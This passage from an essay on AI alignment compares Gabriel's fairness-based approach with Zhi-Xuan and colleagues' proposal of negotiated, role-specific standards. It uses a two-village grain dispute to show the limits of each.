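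Gabriel therefore needs people to converge on terms, and fairness fills the role of the fourth step. But methods for choosing fair terms can give different answers, and people who disagree about fairness may also disagree about which method to use. The poorer village would probably expect a larger share of the grain if people chose the terms without knowing which village they would live in than if it had to win a vote against a more populous neighbour.

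Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to making preferences the target at all. They argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values, that rational people need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that each system instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards. Different systems could then serve different ends while limiting harm.

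Like Gabriel's proposal, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' requires people to agree on terms but not on ends. It also reduces how much they have to agree on at once, because an assistant that helps with letters needs fewer rules than a system that runs the world. But a real negotiation can favour whoever would lose least if it failed, and people may agree on a vague standard because it leaves out what divides them. If the two villages shared an AI adviser, they could quickly agree that it must report the river's level accurately and not withhold either village's letters from the other. They would find it much harder to agree on what it should recommend when asked how to divide the grain.
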